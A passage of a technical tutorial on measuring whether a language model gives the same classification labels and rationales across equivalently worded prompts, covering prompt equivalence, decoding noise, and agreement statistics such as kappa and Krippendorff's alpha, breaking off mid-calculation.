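# Measuring Whether a Model Gives the Same Label and the Same Reason Across Equivalent Prompts

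## One model, several wordings, two outputs to compare

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. People use both for classification tasks, such as identifying the tone of a news article, the party of the senator who wrote a tweet, or whether a joke is sarcastic. The prompt often asks for two outputs, a label (the category) and a rationale (the model's explanation for the label, usually a few sentences of free text).

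Two prompts are equivalent if they ask for the same judgement in different words, so that a competent reader would answer both the same way. Inter-prompt consistency is how much one model's outputs on the same items agree across equivalent prompts. It includes label agreement, for the categories the model assigns, and rationale agreement, for the explanations it gives.

Much of the interest comes from social scientists, who have begun to use language models in place of human coders. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, point out that a prompt that works well may yield different labels when slightly reworded. Another researcher who repeats the study in her own words may therefore get different data from the same texts. Barrie et al. propose checking for this before paying for any validation against human coding,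 and estimate that a scaled-down check costs roughly $3 to $150.

Benchmark scores have the same weakness. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, normally with one wording each. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. On one of the factual benchmarks, GPT-3.5 got 52.3% right in the original wording and 52.7% right when scored by its most common result across all wordings. These two results differed on 16.5% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models on average gave the same answer to every wording for 70–85% of questions and two to four different answers for the rest. Newer models may be steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports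 that five recent model families gave the same moral verdict on nine or ten of ten paraphrase pairs, though with only ten pairs the margin of error is around 20 percentage points.

Rationales matter because people act on them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that programmers typically use automated code review through its explanations and not through the bare verdict. Someone who oversees a model by reading its reasons would want to know whether a trivial change of wording would have produced other reasons for the same verdict. (Whether a rationale supports its own label, and whether it reports what in fact produced that label, are separate questions, known as coherence and faithfulness.)

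### The grid and its four outcomes

The data fit in a grid. Each row is an item, each column is a prompt variant, and each cell holds the label and rationale the model returned for that item under that wording. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,409 captioned images and three wordings per task, which makes 7,227 cells for each model on each task. Measuring agreement means comparing cells within a row. Three columns give three pairs of cells per item, ten give 45, and *k* give *k*(*k* − 1)/2.

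One of their images shows a car under repair, with a caption that brings in Valentine's Day. Take an invented item on that pattern: a photograph of a car on a garage lift, captioned "Happy Valentine's Day to me." The three wordings might be:

- A: "Decide whether this captioned photograph is sarcastic or non-sarcastic, and briefly explain your decision."
- B: "Is this picture, taken together with its caption, sarcastic or non-sarcastic? Give a short reason."
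- C: "Label this image and caption as sarcastic or non-sarcastic, and justify the label in a sentence."

Here is one row that a model could plausibly return.

| Item | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a lift, "Happy Valentine's Day to me" | **Sarcastic.** The caption celebrates a romantic holiday while the picture shows a car repair, and the contrast makes the greeting ironic. | **Sarcastic.** Adding "to me" to a greeting is a stock way of grumbling about an expense. | **Non-sarcastic.** The humour lies in the contrast between a romantic holiday and a car repair, which is a light joke. |

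The answers to A and B give the same label for different reasons. A's reason is the clash between caption and picture, and B's is a turn of phrase. The answers to A and C share a reason but not a label, and those to B and C share neither. The remaining outcome, same label and same reason, would have occurred if wording B had instead produced "Nobody marks Valentine's Day in a garage, so the writer cannot mean it." That rationale shares almost no words with the answer to A but makes the same point.

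All four outcomes occur among people. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied a task in which a reader decides whether a description makes a statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Each annotator judged the same statement twice, once against a written caption and once against the photograph behind the caption, and explained the label each time. The researchers then sorted 850 such pairs of judgements by hand:

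| | Similar reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 234 | 157 |
| **Different label** | 14 | 414 |

The other 31 pairs are presumably those they marked unclear because an explanation was too short or too generic to compare. A statistic computed from the labels alone depends only on the row totals, 391 and 428, so it does not reflect that the annotator changed reasons in 157 (40%) of the 391 same-label pairs.

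The same classification can be applied to a model under reworded prompts, but these proportions can't be used to predict the model's results. The annotators judged first from text and then from a picture, whereas equivalent prompts keep the evidence the same. The 850 pairs also come only from the 170 items (of 225) on which the pattern of disagreement among annotators had changed.

Riedler and colleagues argue that the 14 pairs in the rare cell need not be mistakes. One of their annotators chose neutral because the people described could be in Colorado, and then chose contradiction because "There is no evidence it is Colorado." Both explanations depend on whether anything establishes the place, but the annotator changed their mind about how much missing evidence it takes to call a statement false. The answers to A and C above similarly differ over how pointed a joke must be to count as sarcasm.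 A strict reader could object that the step from contrast to label is part of the reason, so A and C do not share a reason. The cell would then be almost empty by definition.

### Why reasons take judgement and labels do not

That objection doesn't apply to labels, which come from a short closed list, so a program can check whether two of them match. Rationales almost never match word for word, so someone has to supply a rule for when two count as the same. Riedler and colleagues counted two rationales as the same when they rely on the same underlying consideration, whatever the wording. This is about as clear as such a rule gets, but a person still has to apply it. When a second researcher independently sorted 101 of the pairs, the two agreed on 89.1% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of that agreement probably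 came from seeing whether the label changed, which is easy, so agreement on the reasons alone may well have been lower.

Other rules for comparing reasons give different results. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigned each explanation to one of eight types of reasoning, such as "absence of mention" (the text does not give the information) or "inferential knowledge" (norms and expectations about the world). One example statement was that an author's hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators answered "contradiction", one because the author had evidence for the hunches, the other because the text never called them unrealistic. A third gave much the same reason as the second but answered "neutral". Even when all four annotators chose the same label, two of their explanations fell into the same type only 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in another. The reverse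 link was stronger, as annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label.

How often people give different reasons for the same label therefore depends heavily on the rule. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, who named this within-label variation in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), looked for very different explanations behind a shared label and found them in about 13% of items. *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced the eight types, found more than one type of reasoning in 61.2% of 1,002 items whose three explanations all supported the same label. The datasets differ, so the rule cannot explain the whole gap, but it seems likely to explain a good part of it. Comparing the words that annotators highlight as evidence doesn't help much either. In one case from *LiTEx*, two people both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one meant that nobody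 wears the two together and the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

Labels are compared by identity and rationales by similarity, and most of the differences between their metrics follow from this. When the list of labels is closed, one can calculate how often two columns would match by chance and subtract that. No one can list all the reasons a model might have given, so a similarity of 0.7 between two rationales has no obvious chance level to be compared with. Identity also divides a row into clean groups, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Similarity does not guarantee this, since a long rationale A can share one point with B and another with C while B and C have nothing in common.

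### Neighbouring measures with similar names

Several other quantities are called consistency, and the survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) finds no commonly agreed definition of the word. The grid helps distinguish these quantities.

To measure run-to-run consistency, a researcher sends wording A again, unchanged, and compares the new answers with the old. Barrie and colleagues call this intra-prompt stability and measured it over 30 runs. On most of their twelve tasks, the model gave nearly the same labels every time. Under fairly mild rewordings, however, agreement scores for seven of the twelve tasks quickly fell below 0.8 or varied widely, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For two of the seven, malformed answers seem to have been the main cause. A model can therefore look dependable to a researcher who only reruns one prompt.

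Measuring agreement between models requires a second grid, from a second model. Chen and colleagues show an image that two models classified as sarcastic and two others as non-sarcastic, each with a plausible rationale. All four models could still be perfectly consistent across wordings.

Measuring accuracy requires an extra column with the right answers. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, describe a model that became more consistent while its answers got worse. They asked a small model to name the largest planet, using ten paraphrases of the question. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and none appeared more than twice. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters, six of the ten answers were the sun, which raised consistency from 0.2 to 0.6. A column of right answers seldom exists for rationales, and for sarcasm even the right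 label is open to dispute.

Self-consistency is the term most likely to mislead. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) as a way to get better answers. Their method runs one prompt many times, lets the reasoning vary, and keeps the most common final answer. It doesn't measure the effect of wording, and it discards the rationales once the answer is chosen. *Consistency in Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Parcalabescu and Frank that uses the same term for whether similar inputs produce consistent explanations, which is close to rationale agreement. Another survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), lists a "consistency rate" that applies equally to ten different prompts and to five random seeds for one prompt. It is therefore worth checking what varied before interpreting any published figure.

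### Holding chance still

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

The decoding setting matters because two cells in the same row can differ through either the change of wording or random sampling. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding by default. Flouro and Chadwick call it essential because, they argue, any remaining variation must come from inside the model. That is a little too strong, since the same prompt at temperature 0 can still return different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch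 size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. The batch size depends on the server's load, which the user can't control.

Some recent models don't allow greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature setting the user sends. The practical remedy is to run every wording at least twice and compare the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement between repeats of the same wording. If rewording a prompt changes 6% of the labels and repeating it changes 5%, the wording has very little effect. If repeating it changes none, nearly all of the 6% is due to the wording.

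## When two prompts count as equivalent

Running each prompt several times shows how much disagreement the change of wording caused, but not whether the model made a mistake, because the wordings may ask for different things. If one prompt asks whether an article criticises the government and another asks whether it attacks the government, a careful human coder would change some labels too. Agreement across wordings therefore measures the model's consistency only if the wordings ask for the same judgement.

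### A strict and a practical definition

Two prompts are equivalent in the strict sense if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that every possible item has the same correct answer under both. A single counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to rule this out. Two prompts are equivalent in the practical sense if a competent annotator would give the items in the study the same labels under both. Researchers can test this by giving each wording to a separate group of annotators and checking whether labels differ more between the groups than within them.

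The practical definition allows many more variants. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used a version of it to collect ParaNLU, a set of reworded reasoning problems. In most of the problems, a reader decides whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. Suppose a man is standing at a supermarket checkout and the conclusion is that he is smiling. "The man got a discount" makes this more likely, and so does "The man saved 10% with a coupon." The two facts have different truth conditions, because a shop can give a discount without a coupon, but Srikanth et al. accept the second as a paraphrase because the label and the situation stay the same. Another problem asks whether it is okay to cancel a job interview, given that "You are too lazy to get out of bed." Replacing laziness with a lack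 of motivation counted as a paraphrase, but replacing it with feeling sick did not, because illness is a good excuse.

Prompts must meet a stricter standard of equivalence when we compare rationales than when we compare labels. If one prompt mentions a coupon and the other only a discount, an annotator who reads the first may well mention the coupon in her explanation, but one who reads the second can't. Their labels should still match, even though their reasons may differ. A changed rationale should count against a model only if both prompts make the same reasons available.

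*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a more usable rule for whole prompts. Variants are interchangeable only if they keep the same task or scoring criteria, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The rest of the wording can change.

### Hard cases

Changing "criticises" to "attacks" raises the threshold for a yes. A furious editorial gets a yes from both prompts, but a mildly sceptical one gets a yes only from the "criticises" prompt. The prompts are not strictly equivalent, and whether they are practically equivalent depends on how many mild articles the dataset contains. A check on clear-cut items would miss the problem, which is also hard to recognise in the results afterwards. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) labels work tasks by their exposure to automation. When its instructions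 were reworded by machine in three ways, 84–89% of tasks kept the same answer on whether they were exposed at all, and 96–98% stayed within one step of their original exposure level. A slightly stricter or looser wording would produce small shifts like these, but so would noise on borderline tasks.

A prompt with an added "neutral" option is not equivalent to the original under either definition. If the only choices are "for" and "against", a tweet that mentions a politician without taking a side has no correct label, so an annotator who would have chosen "neutral" can only guess. Barrie and colleagues therefore analysed the two-option and three-option versions of such a task separately.

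Prompts that differ only in the order of their answer choices are equivalent under both definitions, since the order doesn't affect which answer is right. Models are still sensitive to it. Messing cites a 2024 study in which minor reorderings moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reordering is therefore a fair test of consistency, but it doesn't test the effect of wording, which is why *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* kept the choices in their original order while rewording the questions. When the order changes, the comparison has to use the content of the chosen answer, not its letter.

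A persona line tells the model who it is supposed to be. This shouldn't matter for a factual question, but for an opinion question it specifies whose opinion to give. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models under 30 such lines, which combined ten descriptions of a respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person" and so on) with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on a map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Whether a large shift counts against a model is debatable, since a person might also answer differently when addressed combatively.

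*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats blurring, brightening and rotating an image as the visual counterpart of rewording, because none of these changes the answer to a question such as which of two animals has longer fur. Swapping the two animals does change the answer, so a consistent model should change its label. Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on the question, though. If the question is whether the caption "Lovely weather" is sarcastic, brightening a photograph of a dark sky enough would change the answer, because the caption would become sincere.

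Faulty variants may account for only a small part of the disagreement in a given study. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that rewording changed 114 of a vision-language model's 861 answers to questions about chest X-rays. Only ten of those changes came from rewrites that had changed the clinical question or reversed its yes-or-no sense. However, this was one model, and the researchers had trained it to be steadier under rewording.

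### Writing and checking the variants

Researchers who write prompt variants by hand have the most control over them, but they can also favour rewordings that preserve their results. Barrie et al. reduce this risk by using a paraphrasing model and raising its temperature in steps. They treat the mild rewordings as a test of consistency and the extreme ones as a stress test.

ParaNLU contains both human and machine paraphrases. Crowd workers who saw the whole problem wrote 7,782 of them, and two paraphrasing models that were given only the sentence to be reworded produced another 7,295. One of the researchers checked whether each paraphrase preserved the label. On a sample of 100 human paraphrases, four checkers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters). The human paraphrases were roughly 20–40% further from the original in word choice than the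 machine ones. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was more consistent on the machine paraphrases in three of the four datasets. The likely reason is that paraphrases close to the original make an easy test, which is also true for current models. The size of the gap may be different for them, since all the models used here are old.

Checking every variant by hand is slow, so researchers look for automatic checks. Srikanth and colleagues considered requiring each text to entail the other but found this too strict, and it would reject the coupon example. Faghih and colleagues asked a language model whether two questions could replace each other in the same context and carried the same assumptions. Comparing embeddings takes less computation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings is used to measure how alike the texts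 are.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied several equivalence checks to an original instruction and four rewordings. The average embedding similarity was 0.93, well above the 0.80 that researchers often use as a cut-off. Three language models put the similarity at 79–84%. Human annotators, who rated whether two prompts required the same evaluation task, gave an average of 76 out of 100. The paper counts this as high equivalence, but an average of 76 leaves room for pairs that the annotators thought were different. The embedding score alone would not reveal this, though the scales aren't directly comparable.

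### Why embedding similarity is a weak filter

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) tested whether embedding distance tracks the differences that matter for experiments that alter a question, or the model's written chain of reasoning, to see whether the model's answer changes. The result means little unless we know whether the answer should change.

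They took 96 questions from four multiple-choice datasets and had a language model rewrite each one to include a mistake. They also altered the reasoning chain for each question, either by putting mistaken versions of some steps in place of the originals or by paraphrasing every step. One annotator then rated all 96 altered questions and all 96 altered chains by how far the change interfered with the original reasoning:

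- 0: the meaning is the same, or the change doesn't interfere with the reasoning
- 1: a small shift that doesn't remove the support for any answer
- 2: the support for an answer is clearly weaker, gone or reversed, but no other listed answer clearly gains it
- 3: the support clearly moves to another listed answer

Le et al. compared these ratings with three automatic measures. The first was embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The second was the change in surprisal, which is how improbable the text is under GPT-2, an older model. The third was a rating by Gemini 3 Flash, which received the annotator's guidelines plus some worked examples. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

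| Measure | Altered questions | Altered reasoning chains |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −0.096 | −0.056 |
| Change in surprisal | 0.066 | −0.283 |
| Language-model judge | 0.885 | 0.888 |

Embedding distance can fail as a measure of whether two prompts are equivalent. In one altered question, a student mixes 25 grams of salt into 500 grams of water instead of 1,000. Only one number has changed, but the right answer is no longer among the options, so the rating is 2. By contrast, calling bacon a vegetable changes the meaning a lot but doesn't affect what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove. A full paraphrase scores 0 even though it changes nearly every word.

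The researchers then ran the judge on 16 existing datasets of reasoning chains, each chain with one altered step. The judge rated more than half of the alterations in every dataset 0 or 1, and for most of the models that had written the chains, it gave a 3 to fewer than 10%. Earlier researchers using these datasets had expected the answers to change, so they may have faulted models for ignoring their own reasoning when the alterations gave no reason to answer differently.

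A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that two prompts are equivalent. A filter that keeps every paraphrase scoring above 0.80 would probably keep the example with the halved water, as well as a prompt in which a one-word change moves a threshold. It could also discard free paraphrases that a person would accept, leaving close rewordings that make the test easy.

Embeddings may still be useful as a filter. Le et al. used 16 of the questions as worked examples for the judge, so each correlation rests on 80 pairs and has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. That rules out a strong relation in this sample, but the sample is unusual. Most of the alterations were deliberate mistakes, and many probably changed only a few words, which would have had little effect on embedding distance. A real batch of paraphrases also contains garbled and off-topic ones, and embeddings may detect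 those well enough. The study also tested only one small embedding model.

The human ratings have limits too. A second annotator rated 18 alterations of each kind. The two annotators agreed well on the altered questions (a weighted kappa of 0.855), less well on the chains (0.649), and very little on the chains that the first annotator had rated 1 or 2 (0.192). The judge also had an advantage over embedding distance because it was given the answer options and the reasoning. It might be sensible to use embeddings to discard the garbled variants, a language model that is given the task to check the rest, and people to decide the borderline cases.

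A rating of 0 is also no guarantee for rationales. One question asks which has more mass, a litre of feathers or a litre of iron nails. The altered version has two litres of nails and rates 0, because the nails are heavier either way. But the original reasoning relied on the two volumes being equal, which is no longer true, so a good explanation ought to change. (One of the four small models in the study changed its answer instead. Across the datasets, these models often changed more than 20% of their answers after a zero-rated alteration to the question.)

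### Separating wording from noise

Even when variants are equivalent, some disagreement comes from chance. Suppose a model labels an item "sarcastic" 90% of the time under wording A and 70% under wording B. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and two runs of B with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, for an average of 0.30. One run of A and one of B disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. A researcher who ran each wording once on many such items would find 34% disagreement and might blame the wording, but running the same wording twice would produce 30% on average.

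If a model gives one of two labels with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another, the disagreement between wordings exceeds the average disagreement within them by (*p* − *q*)². A difference of 20 percentage points between *p* and *q* therefore adds only 4 points of disagreement. Detecting it requires a precise estimate of the disagreement within wordings, which takes many items or many repeats. One run per wording provides no such estimate. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run for each version of each question, so it describes its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

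The effect of rewording can be compared with the noise across repeats only if both are measured the same way. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times in the original form and 30 times in each of five reworded forms. GPT-5's answers were significantly more alike across wordings than across repeats. This is odd, because answers to different wordings also vary by chance. The likely explanation is that the researchers compared single answers for the repeats but averages of 30 answers for the rewordings, and averaging removes most of the noise. The rewordings also asked for different kinds of reasoning, such as starting from a prior belief and updating it, so they weren't equivalent by Messing's rule. For the models they ran themselves, Nguyen and Ahmad measured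 noise at temperature 1 and the effect of wording at temperature 0, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other.

A small estimate of noise can also mislead. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its results to repeated runs, but that figure seems to cover only shifts that affect a whole run at once. Chance changes on individual questions would fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

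On current models the baseline is often far from zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) had seven commercial models judge whether documents about medical devices met a given requirement, state a reason and quote the evidence. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days, using two services for each model. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service, the label changed for at least one prompt. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave differing results within one day, for five of the models on their developers' own services.

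| Model | Label | Cited passages | Text of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 70 |

Two runs of the same prompt on Claude Opus 5.5 gave different labels 8% of the time, so 8% is the model's baseline for label changes on this task. Rationales need a separate baseline because the cited evidence usually changed on more prompts than the label did.

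Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, but one or two changed overnight. A researcher who ran wording A on Monday and wording B on Tuesday would mistake this for an effect of wording. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) ran all 30 repeats of its 50 baseline prompts within a single day and alternated between models. Mixing the repeats and variants in random order, on the same items, would be safer still. The items should be the same because borderline ones are the most likely to change under both repetition and rewording, so easier items would give a baseline rate of change that is too low.

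### What still varies at temperature zero

Noise comes from both sampling and arithmetic, and the remedies differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, addresses only sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 also leaves rounding differences from batching, and the setting isn't always available. Eight of Suzuki's 14 combinations rejected it, and four more accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

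Rounding changes which token a model picks only when the top two are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small model make 32,640 token choices, first on one text at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices (0.19%), and in all 62 the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing. In a further comparison of number formats, batching changed 320 choices in bfloat16 (a coarse 16-bit format), 45 in a finer 16-bit format and none in 32-bit.

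A rate of 0.19% hardly matters for a one-token label, but it matters for a rationale. If each token changed independently at that rate, a 200-token rationale would diverge at some point in about 32% of runs, and everything after that point would follow from different text. When a model writes its reasons before its label, the divergence can also affect the label.

Suzuki switched off this source of noise by running the open model Gemma 4 31B on a private server, with software that made each result independent of the batch. The model returned identical output for all 350 requests but took 18% longer. With the feature off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on five.

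A deterministic setup removes the noise but not the near-ties. If "sarcastic" is only slightly more probable than another label under wording A, the model will return "sarcastic" every time, and under wording B it may return the other label every time. Messing notes that greedy decoding hides this kind of uncertainty. The wording did change the label, but a stray comma might have done the same. Finding out requires trying several variants, or sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature to see how close the two labels are.

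## Measuring label agreement: from counting matches to Krippendorff's alpha

Once a researcher has a set of equivalent wordings and an estimate of the noise, she still has to turn a grid of labels into a number. There are several common ways to do this, and the same labels can look steady under one and shaky under another. Take a small grid in which a model labels ten captioned pictures as sarcastic (S) or non-sarcastic (N) under three wordings:

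| Items | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | S | S | S |
| 5–8 | N | N | N |
| 9 | S | S | N |
| 10 | S | N | N |

The grid has 30 labels, 15 S and 15 N. Real labels are often lopsided, which distorts some of the coefficients, but equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

### Counting matches

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that match. If *m* of the *k* wordings give an item a particular label, they form *m*(*m* − 1)/2 matching pairs. The item's raw agreement is the sum of these over all the labels, divided by the total number of pairs, *k*(*k* − 1)/2. Items 1 to 8 have three matching pairs out of three. Items 9 and 10 have one each, because the odd label matches neither of the others. In total, 26 of the 30 pairs match, so raw agreement is 0.867.

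It can help to calculate this for each pair of wordings separately. A and B agree on nine items, as do B and C, but A and C agree on only eight. A produces six S labels, B five and C four. Perhaps the model labels items as sarcastic more readily under wording A than under wording C, although a difference of two items is far too small to establish this.

A simpler measure is the share of items with any disagreement, here two out of ten, or 20%. Faghih and colleagues call it the non-determinism rate, a slightly confusing name because they measured it with deterministic decoding. It's easy to explain, but it depends heavily on the number of wordings. Suppose each wording of an item has an independent 95% chance of producing the model's usual label. Three wordings would then disagree on about 14% of items and ten wordings on about 40%, although expected raw agreement would be 0.905 in both cases.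 Shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of wordings.

The third measure is the modal share, which is the fraction of an item's *k* wordings that produced its most common label. Flouro and Chadwick call this PC@k (paraphrase consistency) and call its mean over a dataset "semantic stability". The modal share is 1 for items 1 to 8 and 2/3 for items 9 and 10, so the mean is 0.933.

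The lowest possible modal share depends on the task. With two labels and three wordings it is 0.667, and a model that guessed at random would average 0.75. With ten wordings of an open question, where every answer might be different, it is 0.1. A score of 0.6, which is impossible in the first case, could therefore be quite good in the second. The mean can also hide a wide spread across questions, so Flouro and Chadwick reported how many questions scored low or high. On 50 factual questions their unmodified model averaged 0.44, with 64% of the questions below 0.5 and 10% at 0.8 or above.

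These measures can give very different impressions of the same model, even when both are accurate. Faghih and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The labels differed across wordings for 39.8% of the questions, yet the mean modal share was 86.1%.

Entropy measures how widely the labels spread. For one item it is

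*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of wordings that produced a given label and the sum runs over the labels. It is 0 when all the wordings agree and 1 bit when two labels split evenly. Items 9 and 10 have an entropy of 0.918 bits each, which makes the mean for the grid 0.184. Entropy separates some cases that have the same modal share. If six of ten wordings produce one label and the other four all produce a second, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If those four produce four different labels, it is 1.77.

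Researchers often rescale entropy, and the result depends on what they divide by. Faghih and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, so a score of 1 means that every paraphrase produced a different label. With three paraphrases, dividing by log₂ 3 turns 0.184 into 0.116. Dividing instead by the logarithm of the number of possible labels, here two, leaves it at 0.184, because log₂ 2 is 1. The term "normalised entropy" could reasonably describe either result.

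Faghih and colleagues also report an "IID-mismatch rate", 1 − Σ *p*², which is the probability that two randomly drawn wordings produce different labels. It is lower than one minus raw agreement because the draw may pick the same wording twice, and a wording always matches itself. For the grid, the rate is 0.089, whereas the share of mismatched pairs is 0.133. Multiplying the rate by *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of wordings, gives the share of mismatched pairs. This factor is 3/2 here but only 10/9 with ten wordings.

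Before measuring agreement, someone has to decide what counts as the same label, and this choice can easily matter more than the choice of formula. Faghih and colleagues scored their mathematics questions twice, first with the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and then with every distinct numerical answer as its own label. For Llama-3 8B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the mean modal share was 91.7% with the first method and 60.0% with the second. The model often gave several different wrong answers to the same question, and the first method counts those as agreement.

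### Subtracting agreement by chance

Two wordings can also get the same label by chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an artificial example in which two observers each answer "yes" for 20 of 100 people. They both answer "yes" for 4 people and "no" for 64, so they agree on 68%. Two observers who each answered "yes" at random 20% of the time would also be expected to agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. The raw figure is therefore no evidence that either observer's answers depended on the person being observed.

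The kappa coefficients correct for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the improvement over chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. In the example, κ is 0.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and calculates *P*ₑ from each rater's own label proportions. Wording A produced S for 60% of the items and wording B for 50%, so *P*ₑ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. κ is also 0.8 for B and C. For A and C, *P*ₑ is 0.48 and κ is 0.615. The average κ over the three pairs is 0.738.

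Fleiss extended kappa to more than two raters in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). His version pools all the labels to find the proportion of each. Half of the 30 labels are S, so *P*ₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ = (0.867 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.733.

The two methods give different scores when a wording shifts the overall proportions of labels. Cohen's kappa uses each wording's own proportions. Because A produces more S labels than C, this lowers the agreement expected by chance and raises their score slightly, to 0.615 from the 0.6 that pooled proportions would give. Pooling seems the better choice for a researcher who wants to know whether rewording changes how often the model finds sarcasm, because the shift is part of what she is trying to detect.

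Fleiss' kappa also allows different raters for different items, provided that each item has the same number of raters. In Fleiss' own example, reproduced in R Documentation's *diagnoses*, six raters diagnosed each of 30 psychiatric patients, and the set of raters varied between patients. Each question in a benchmark study likewise has its own paraphrases, so there is no fixed pair of wordings across the dataset for Cohen's kappa to compare. It can be hard to keep the same number of wordings for every question, though. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that failed their checks, which could leave some questions with more wordings than others.

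### Building Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha removes the need for equal numbers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if there is no disagreement and 0 if there is as much as chance would produce. It can also be negative. If two wordings gave opposite labels to all ten items, five S and five N each, alpha would be −0.9, and the likeliest explanation would be a bug that reversed the labels of one of them. (If every label in the grid is the same, *D*ₑ is zero and alpha is undefined.)

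Krippendorff calculates both quantities from what he calls a coincidence matrix, a table of how often each pair of labels occurs together within an item.

1. List the ordered pairs of labels within each item, so that every pair appears once in each direction. An item with three labels has six ordered pairs.
2. Divide each item's pairs by the number of its labels minus one, which is 2 here. An item with three labels then contributes 3 units to the table. Without this step, items with many labels would count for too much.
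3. Add up the units. Each SSS item puts 3 in the S–S cell, and each NNN item puts 3 in the N–N cell. Item 9 (SSN) puts 1 in S–S, 1 in S–N and 1 in N–S. Item 10 (SNN) puts 1 in N–N, 1 in S–N and 1 in N–S.

| | S | N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| **N** | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| **Total** | 15 | 15 | 30 |

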